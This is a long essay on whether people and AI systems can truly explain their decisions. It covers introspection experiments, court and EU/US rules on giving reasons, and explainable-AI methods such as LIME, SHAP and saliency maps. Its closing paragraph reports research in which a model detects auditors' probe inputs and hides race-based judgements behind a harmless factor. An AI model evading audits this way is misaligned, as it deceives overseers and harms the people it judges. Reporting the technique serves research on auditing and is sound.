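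According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and his colleagues suggest that people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that people know much about why they do what they do. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 radio interview, he told a journalist that when a writer chooses the next word in a sentence, a word comes to mind and seems to fit, but the writer has no idea why. "Retrospectively, you can make up a story," Hinton said, adding that the story would probably be partly true but incomplete. He also said that good doctors often recognise an illness at a glance without much reasoning. His remark about stories concerned word choice, though, and a lender who spends an hour on a file may remember more of her reasoning than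 a writer does.

Experimental evidence supports part of Hinton's view. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

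In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning pairs like "ocean–moon" raised the average frequency of related answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students gave reasons such as that their mothers used it, and almost never mentioned the word pairs. But since 10% gave the related answer without learning the pairs, about half of the students who gave it after learning them would probably have done so anyway, and their reasons may have been true.

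People can also name influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering the actual cause. In several studies, the researchers described the experiment to people who hadn't taken part. These people's guesses about what would influence the participants closely resembled the participants' own mistaken reports. A loan officer may similarly cite missed payments because they are a well-known reason to refuse a loan.

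On this theory, people report the cause of their behavior correctly when the true cause is also the plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a driver who says he stopped because the light was changing. A loan officer who refuses everyone with three missed payments, because the bank's rulebook requires it, can probably explain her refusals correctly. One who goes by her overall impression of each applicant is more likely to give a plausible but wrong reason, as the people choosing stockings did.

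The researchers acknowledge that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also accept that people might do better if interrupted during a decision or trained to observe their own thinking. Critics who reanalysed a related experiment found that its participants had some insight into their own thinking.

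### Defending a choice one did not make

In a Swedish experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

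Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including the switches they reported later, they detected no more than 26%. Even when the two faces looked quite different and people could take as long as they liked, they noticed at most 27% of the switches at the time. Many then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen.

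Independent raters compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotional involvement. By these measures, people defend choices they didn't make as well as choices they did, so a confident, detailed explanation is not evidence that the speaker, whether a loan officer or a chatbot, is reporting the real reasons for the decision.

The experiment does not show that people choose without reasons, or that their explanations of real choices are usually false. Nothing important depended on the choice of face, and participants had no notes to consult, whereas a loan officer has the file in front of her. But low interest probably doesn't fully explain why participants missed the switch. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, notes that many people still miss it when researchers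 take attention and engagement into account. Johansson also told *The Psychologist* that later interviews had ruled out participants noticing something odd but being afraid to mention it.

### Having no reason, or giving up on one

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt went further and argued that people can hold firm moral judgements without any reasons. He and his colleagues told participants a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged anyone who disapproved, pointing to the contraception if they mentioned birth defects and to the lack of harm if they mentioned emotional damage. Many eventually said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. The share of participants who said that what the couple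 did was OK rose only from 20% to 32% by the end.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, think that most of these people did have reasons. In three studies, participants tended not to believe the story's claim that the sex had been harmless, which is a good reason to disapprove. Participants may also have thought that incest is wrong even when it does no harm, but the interviewer accepted only harm as a reason. An interviewer could still get people to say they had no reasons, though they later took this back. When Royzman and colleagues accounted for participants' beliefs about harm and about right and wrong, the estimated number who were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero.

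Haidt's claim is therefore much less secure than the other findings. The doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018) notes that the direct evidence for dumbfounding came from a single study, which Haidt and his colleagues did in 2000. Royzman and colleagues' criticism also applies when someone questions a decider. Suppose an officer refuses a loan because she thinks the applicant's payslip is forged, and her manager tells her to assume that it is genuine. She may then say that the application just felt wrong, even though she had a good reason that the manager wouldn't let her use.

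### Reasons to ask more of machines

The stocking and switched-face studies support Zerilli and colleagues' point that people's sincere accounts of what moved them are often unreliable. It still seems reasonable to ask more of a machine if it can do better than a person with little extra effort.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard of this kind. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and the automatic control system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, one could say that the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. That explanation is true, but it omits the fact engineers most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on one sensor.

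Günther and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that people malfunction too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than a wish to insult people does. But nobody can yet trace most human decisions through the brain or easily rewire it, whereas engineers can often examine and change an algorithm. They add that people are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, because people design algorithms. They regard the higher standard for algorithms as a default that other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system, can outweigh.

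They also argue that an everyday explanation may not exist. An image-recognition network might detect dogs by multiplying and dividing pixel values in a way that matches no human concept. Any explanation in terms of beliefs would then be a guess, leaving only a description of the network's design. This problem is serious for image recognition but less so for a lending model, whose inputs include income and missed payments. Even for the image network, a description of the design would mostly help engineers. The argument therefore supports giving investigators access to a system more than it supports sending a loan applicant a list of weights.

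Another difference is that a person can face cross-examination and punishment. A lawyer can confront a loan officer with her emails and her decisions about other applicants, and if she has lied she may lose her job. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines don't have this problem. But the bank has motives even if its model has none. It may save money by not checking the model, so the threat has to fall on the bank. Cross-examination is also better at exposing lies than honest mistakes. An officer who doesn't know that a crumpled coat influenced her can't admit it, however skilfully the lawyer questions her. (Language models can answer questions as well, but their accounts of themselves can also be false.)

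People share a background that helps them guess how others will go wrong. A manager knows that an officer may be tired at five o'clock, or too kind to someone from her home town. Machines make stranger mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues mention that face-recognition systems trained mainly on white faces may reject an Asian applicant's passport photograph because his eyes appear closed, when a passport clerk could see that they were open. But the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies shared the participants' background and made the same wrong guesses. Familiarity probably helps people anticipate ordinary lapses more than it helps them detect hidden influences.

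The scale of a system's errors also matters. Suppose a bank has 50 loan officers who each decide 400 applications a year, and that 2% of applicants missed payments because they were in hospital. If five officers ignore this excuse, they will treat about 40 people unfairly. If a model with no information about hospital stays replaces all 50 officers, it will treat all 400 unfairly, and none of them can turn to a more sympathetic officer.

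Zerilli and colleagues answer that some people's decisions, such as those of supreme court judges, also have enormous effects, and that the standard should depend on the stakes rather than on who or what decides. That seems right, though in practice it still means holding a model that handles 20,000 applications to a higher standard than an officer who handles 400. The bank's written lending policy also affects every applicant, so it should have to meet the same standard as the model.

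Members of a committee have to justify themselves to one another, but Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this helps them avoid some of the weaknesses of a single human decider. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people trying to jump the queue for a photocopier succeeded more often if they added "because I have to make copies", even though that is no reason to let them go first. An informal queue is very different from a parole board, but the result suggests that people can demand reasons without paying much attention to how good they are.

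### Trying the decision again

Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. But algorithms can be more transparent in one respect, because a bank can rerun its model with one fact changed, whereas a judge can't decide the same case again as if for the first time.

Psychologists work around this by comparing groups. Nisbett and Wilson showed that position influenced people's choice of stockings, but could not tell whether it had influenced any particular person. If researchers gave 200 judges a file with the prisoner's race altered in half the copies, they would learn how race tends to affect judges' decisions, but could not tell one prisoner why he had lost. The bank can test an individual decision by rerunning the applicant's file without the missed payments, and see that she would have got the loan.

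This kind of test covers only the facts that testers think to change, and some changes produce impossible applicants, such as one with a spotless payment record whose credit score still reflects missed payments. The test also can't show that missed payments should count.

No judge or loan officer could give a complete account of the inner process behind a decision, so neither people nor AI should have to give one before being allowed to decide. But the applicant can still reasonably ask the bank for a good reason for refusing her, and for evidence that this reason affected the result. With a human officer, she would have to take it largely on trust that the reason affected the result. The bank can test its model in seconds, so it can't refuse to provide evidence on the grounds that its loan officers never had to.

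## What do legal duties to give reasons require?

Where the loan applicant lives and who refused her determine whether she has a legal right to a good reason, or to evidence that the reason affected the result. The most developed standards apply to public officials, whose reasons courts have reviewed for decades.

### How courts judge the reasons people give

Linda Porter, a Romany Gypsy, lived for years in a mobile home on protected land she owned in Buckinghamshire, without planning permission. A planning inspector eventually let her stay, mainly because she was in poor health and had nowhere else to go. The council complained that he had not properly explained how he treated her unlawful occupation. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that his reasons were good enough.

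Lord Brown's summary of the law in that case has become the standard English test. Reasons can be brief and need not mention every consideration, but they must be intelligible and show how the decider resolved the main disputed issues. They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decider understood the law and decided rationally, and they should help a disappointed applicant judge her chances with a different application. A court will intervene only if poor reasons have seriously disadvantaged the person complaining.

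American courts ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), began when the federal road safety agency scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had found that nearly all manufacturers would choose belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. The U.S. Supreme Court said this did not justify giving up on airbags, which the agency had not considered requiring. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. Its decision fails if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

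In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada put more weight on how a decision affects the person. It held that the more severe the consequences, the more the reasons must show that the decision-maker considered them. Reasons must also follow a coherent chain of analysis, fit the facts and the law, and respond to the main arguments. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false Canadian identities. An official cancelled his citizenship certificate under an exception for the children of foreign governments' representatives and employees. The official had not addressed strong legal evidence that the exception covered only people with diplomatic immunity, and the court restored his citizenship. Like the American courts under the Chenery rule, it would not uphold a poorly reasoned decision by supplying better reasons of its own.

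Taken together, the three cases suggest that an adequate set of reasons contains:

- the decider's findings on the main disputed facts,
- the rule or policy she applied, and what she took it to mean,
- the steps that lead from those facts and that rule to the result,
- an answer to the strongest objections and the obvious alternatives,
- enough detail for the person affected to decide whether to appeal or try again.

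A letter that gave only the reason "your score was too low" would fail on almost every point. Reasons can be adequate even if the judges would have decided differently; another inspector, for example, could have refused Porter permission and explained the refusal equally well.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by a team of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard of explanation as people, at least for now. The team thought this was usually technically feasible, though sometimes onerous. However, judges developed the standard for public bodies, and private banks do not have to meet it when they refuse loans. Legislators have written separate rules for those refusals.

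### Automated decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. For decisions that rest on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

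Lenders often buy credit scores from an agency, which once left applicants unable to get an explanation from either company. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision, but the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency can therefore owe an explanation even if a loan officer signs the refusal.

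A dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract led the Court to consider what an explanation must contain. The operator refused the contract to an Austrian customer, known as CK, because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had given her neither meaningful information about the logic of the check nor a sufficient account of why it couldn't. Officials then had to enforce that ruling, but it was unclear what the agency had to disclose.

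In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

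The agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company which thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not bypass this weighing by exempting trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision had done. This is a sensible compromise, though a customer who is refused the information has to trust that the authority or court understood it.

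*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, treats the judgment as confirming a genuine right to an explanation of specific decisions. But *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026) notes that the Court left open what counts as "meaningful". A bank can therefore still be unsure how much to tell an applicant, even if it knows that a formula is too much and a score alone is too little.

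The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026, sets a more specific rule for loans. Under Article 18(8), if a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of her data, she can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Because the processing only has to be "involved", a bank can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve each refusal. This largely addresses Michael Veale's worry, in his evidence to the Lords committee, about safeguards that cover only fully automated decisions.

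Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to explanation for people affected by decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and public benefits. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A rejected job applicant could use this right even if a manager made the final choice. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Although credit scoring is on the high-risk list, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that borrowers must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead.

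Article 86 is also of little practical use at present. It kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of answers the European Commission prepared while the delay was still a proposal, explains that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then.

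Many systems may remain exempt even after that date. Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On that wording, a company that installs a hiring program in 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could keep it outside Article 86 indefinitely.

### An answer the bank could send

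Suppose the invented bank is in an EU country and the applicant asks why it refused her. The following letter would probably satisfy the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive:

> On 1 December we refused your application for a loan of €5,000. A computer program made this decision, and no member of staff looked at your application. The program used the records of our past borrowers to estimate your risk of default at 27%. We refuse everyone above 20%, because we lose about four times as much on a default as we earn on a repaid loan. Two facts raised your estimate. You told us that your income is €1,700 a month, and a credit agency told us that you missed three card payments between March and May 2025. Your estimate would have been 16% if you had missed no payments, or 18% if your income had been €2,600 a month. Either change alone would have been enough for us to give you the loan. The estimate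 may be wrong for you, because the program has no information about why you missed the payments and is less accurate for people who have recently moved here from abroad. You can tell us if any of these facts are wrong or if we should consider anything else. You can also ask for a review by a member of staff who has the authority to approve the loan, or complain to the data protection authority.

The bank's letter to the applicant lists the data, where they came from and what the program did with them. It describes two changes, either of which would have reversed the result, and the bank can confirm this by rerunning the model. The letter also covers the risks of the processing and gives the applicant a way to respond. If the bank thinks its cut-off is a trade secret, it can ask the authority to decide whether the applicant may see the cut-off.

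A real lending model may use hundreds of facts instead of two, and then the bank has to choose which to mention. An honest selection would start with the facts that most affected her estimate, but their effects can interact, and two methods of ranking them may produce different lists.

The letter is strong on facts and rules by the standard courts apply to officials. It can't yet address her strongest objection, that she was in hospital when she missed the payments, because the bank hasn't heard it. The employee who reviews the case will have to answer it. The letter's only justification for the cut-off is what it saves the bank, and there is no argument that lenders should be free to hold a low income against people.

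### The United States and Canada

American law has no general right to an explanation, so people seeking one have relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Two cases show how much the outcomes of these claims can differ.

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, which rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. The court said that he could check the answers and records used to calculate the score,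 and that the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from letting a score determine a sentence and required reports to include written warnings about the program's limits.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. Loomis could correct a wrong date of birth, but he could not find out whether the program gave his age too much weight. The judge said the other reasons were enough for the same sentence, and they may have been, but the experiments on choice and self-knowledge give some reason to doubt that anyone can tell how much a number has influenced them.

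Houston's school district scored teachers with a private company's program that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculations. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court held that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because, without access to the method, they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The court rejected their separate argument that using the scores was irrational. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

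The two cases are compatible, since the Wisconsin court could rely on a judge's separate reasons and the Houston court was only deciding whether a trial should go ahead. But the Houston court understood the problem better. A teacher could have lost her job because of an error in the code or the data, and nobody in a position to object could have found the error.

Borrowers have a more direct right to reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it require an American lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The lender can't simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It could comply with two short, true phrases, one about insufficient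 income and the other about late payments, without telling her its estimate for her, the cut-off or what would have changed the result.

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned lenders that a model's complexity didn't excuse them from explaining its decisions. It withdrew the circulars in May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the statutory duty to give reasons remains. So a lender is still breaking the law if its model is too opaque for it to give accurate reasons. Some states and cities are adding their own rules. Colorado, for example, will require explanations of consequential automated decisions from January 2027.

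Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact before using it, and their duties increase with that impact. For the more serious decisions, the explanation must describe the system's role, the data and criteria it used, and its output. It must also include a justification of the decision and the main factors behind it. The Directive is unusual in requiring both an explanation and a justification, and an official who followed it carefully would produce reasons close to those the court demanded in *Vavilov*.

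### Should the law ask for justification instead?

Górski thinks European law should be read in a similar way. Engineers developed the usual methods of explaining AI for their own purposes, such as finding faults in a model, and he argues that the resulting explanations do little for consumers. If a bank tells a loan applicant that his age contributed 40% towards his rejection, he doesn't learn why age should matter or what he can do about it. A lender that supplies such figures complies formally without helping anyone, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

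Some evidence supports his complaint. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts the kind of explanations that current methods produce and asked for their views on these under the GDPR. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Most borrowers will struggle with them too if legal experts do.

Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge may nearly always agree with the expert, but she can't write in her judgment that the expert decided the case. She has to set out the facts and the law and argue from them to her conclusion. Górski wants the bank to argue the same way from the facts of the application and the relevant legal and contractual rules, but he doesn't expect it to explain the model's calculations.

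Górski finds support in the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires an explanation of the "significance and effects" of the processing as well as its logic. This wording shows that a formula isn't enough, but it concerns how the processing affected the decision, which a bank could describe accurately without showing that the decision was right. His argument is stronger when it relies on the guidelines that European data protection authorities use for Article 22, under which companies should explain why they consider the data and the profile relevant. The Directive also limits lenders to information that is relevant, necessary and proportionate. A bank that penalized applicants for typing in capital letters would have trouble defending the practice, even if such typing predicted defaults well.

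These rules require a bank to justify the factors it uses, but not to justify each refusal in full. The bank also can't replace the true reasons with better ones, because *Dun & Bradstreet* requires it to explain the principles "actually applied". Górski suggests that a language model could write the justifications from the applicant's data and the results of technical explanation methods, with a set of logical rules to constrain it. He acknowledges that language models can invent facts. If the technical results were wrong, the justification would also be wrong, and probably more persuasive than the figures it replaced.

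In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of legal duties to give reasons. Having to give reasons makes officials decide more carefully, helps people challenge decisions, respects both sides as people who can reason, and makes authority easier to accept. The first purpose depends on a human decider who knows she will have to explain herself, whereas a trained model produces the same output whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that machine explanations largely fail to serve the first three purposes but serve the fourth well, so they may lead people to accept decisions they should contest.

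They are right about the model, but people at the bank choose its data and its cut-off. A manager who knows that every refused applicant will receive a true list of reasons may well remove a factor she would be ashamed to see in it. The duty can influence her only if the list is true, and current technology doesn't ensure that it is. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya, Huber and colleagues compared what several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, require from explanations of AI. They found that the requirements differ between areas and that existing methods don't fully meet them. The most serious shortcomings were in describing the model correctly and in reliably indicating how far to trust the explanation.

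## Why can a deep-learning system not simply state its reasons?

A deep network holds a complete record of how it reaches an output, but the record consists of numbers. Suppose the bank's model is a small network by current standards, which takes in 100 facts about an applicant and passes them through two layers of 1,000 units each. It has about 1.1 million weights, and every estimate takes one multiplication per weight. Someone who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would need almost thirteen days to reproduce the applicant's 0.27, and they still wouldn't know why she was a bad risk.

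Unlike MYCIN, the network has no written rules to print, and looking for the unit that stands for missed payments would probably not help either. Training rewards accurate estimates and does not require each unit to stand for one thing. Missed payments might slightly change the output of 400 units, each of which also responds to income, the age of the account and combinations that nobody has a word for. If engineers retrain the network from different random starting weights, the estimates may be much the same even though the individual weights are quite different.

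Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes models that a company keeps secret from models that are too complicated for anyone to understand. A bank could publish every weight in its network and cure only the secrecy. Engineers therefore usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method works out after the decision. (A language model can also write out reasons in sentences, but they may not be the true ones.)

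### Four ways to explain an output

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, the method that fits a simple formula around one decision, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It works in four steps:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the application, for example with a higher income or fewer missed payments.
2. It runs the model on each copy and records the estimate.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the real application.
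4. It fits the formula to these results and keeps only a few factors.

In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can then decide whether to believe the prediction. But because the copies are random, a second run can produce a somewhat different formula. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

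Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953, as part of game theory, to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among the partners. For the loan, the amount to divide is the difference between 0.10, the estimate for someone with an ordinary income and a clean record, and the applicant's 0.27. The method starts at 0.10, changes one fact at a time to match the applicant, and records how much each change adds. Because the two facts interact, these amounts depend on which fact changes first, so the method averages over both orders.

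| Order of changes | Added by low income | Added by missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.06 (from 0.10 to 0.16) | 0.11 (from 0.16 to 0.27) |
| Payments first | 0.09 (from 0.18 to 0.27) | 0.08 (from 0.10 to 0.18) |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.095 |

Low income gets 0.075 and missed payments get 0.095, which add up to the full rise of 0.17. Twenty facts would give about a million combinations to run, so SHAP, the usual software, estimates the values from a sample of them.

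The figures also depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If that person has the same low income but a clean record, missed payments get 0.11 and income gets zero, because the two incomes don't differ. Neither set of figures is wrong, but a bank that wanted to avoid talking about income could choose this comparison.

To explain a decision about an image, engineers usually draw a heat map, also called a saliency map. Back-propagation, which is also used in training, calculates how much the output would change if a given pixel were slightly brighter, and the program colours the pixels that have the largest effect. Other versions add up these effects along a path from a blank image to the actual one, or pass the output backwards through the layers and divide it among the pixels.

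Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals to help people understand decisions, contest them and get a better result next time. A program searches for the smallest change to the application that would reverse the outcome. The bank's letter gave the applicant two true counterfactuals, since either an ordinary income or a clean record would have led to approval. Which change is smaller depends on how one compares €900 a month with three missed payments. She may be able to find a better-paid job, but she can't undo the missed payments.

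All four methods describe only what the model does. If the bank raised its limit to 0.33, the applicant would get her loan, but her Shapley values would still be 0.075 and 0.095. The counterfactuals include the limit without justifying it. If a clerk had scrambled the old loan records before training, the model would have learned nonsense, but all four methods would still produce equally tidy results.

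### What explanations have uncovered

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, until a psychologist found that it was reacting to its questioner's posture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the same fault in a program that recognised horses. The paper compares two image classifiers, a deep network and one using an older technique called Fisher vectors, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the usual test. For pictures of horses, the network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older program's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

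The researchers then tested what the heat maps suggested. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older program's confidence that the pictures showed a horse dropped sharply, while the deep network's answers hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older program's answer switched from "car" to "horse". These results are much better evidence than the heat maps alone, which only suggested what to test.

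The deep network also relied on a shortcut. It needed square pictures, so engineers had padded the edges of the others, and it had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding next to a plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through the heat maps themselves, and found it only when a program sorted large numbers of maps into groups.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a more dangerous error, found in the mid-1990s when researchers were developing models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one set of records, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to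 one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. But another program, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Sending them home because a model had learned this pattern would have taken away the treatment that was saving them.

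The researchers discovered the asthma problem by reading the rule in the other program, not by explaining the neural network, and reasoned that the network must have learned the rule too. They knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, but not what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also look safe because doctors treat them aggressively. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could see the effect of asthma and reverse it. An explanation of the network's output for one asthmatic patient might have revealed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to ask for it and knew enough medicine to recognize the error.

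### Explanations that ignore or hide the model

A heat map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing networks' trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output, until no trained weights were left. A map that showed what the network had learned should have changed completely. Simple gradient maps did change, and so did those from a method called GradCAM, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same throughout.

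Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the training pictures, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. For a picture of a 0, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had recognised it. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

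*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task may have influenced these results. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the right label, and Guided Backpropagation passed by highlighting that object. The method may be better than it first appeared, but a doctor looking at one scan can't run such a test and has no correct heat map to compare with hers.

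Even a saliency map that depends on the network shows only which parts of an image affect the network's output. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produced almost identical maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute".

Different explanation methods also give different results for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 of them had often encountered such disagreements. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy as contributing to the refusal and another showed it as counting against refusal.

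The researchers then compared six methods on four collections of data. In a network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, which had only seven factors, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes produced rankings that were closer to opposite than to identical. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two heat-map methods showed almost no agreement when they ranked individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

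*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Some of the instability is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the factors are closely correlated, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together among the bank's borrowers, and the bank trains two equally accurate models, one relying more on income and the other more on rent. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, and a ranking that leaves the order of income and rent open is incomplete. An applicant asking about one fixed model doesn't need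 stability. But if the bank retrains its model every month, she may hear in May that her main problem was income and in June that it was rent, although nothing about her or the model's accuracy has changed.

A dishonest company can also mislead an honest auditor who runs LIME or SHAP herself, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Unlike in fairwashing, the company doesn't have to supply a false explanation of its own. LIME and SHAP feed the model altered copies, many of which are unlike any real person, with 2.7 previous convictions, for example, so a second program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built a system that judged real defendants in the COMPAS data solely by race and labelled every black defendant high-risk. Whenever it detected an altered copy, it used a harmless made-up factor instead.

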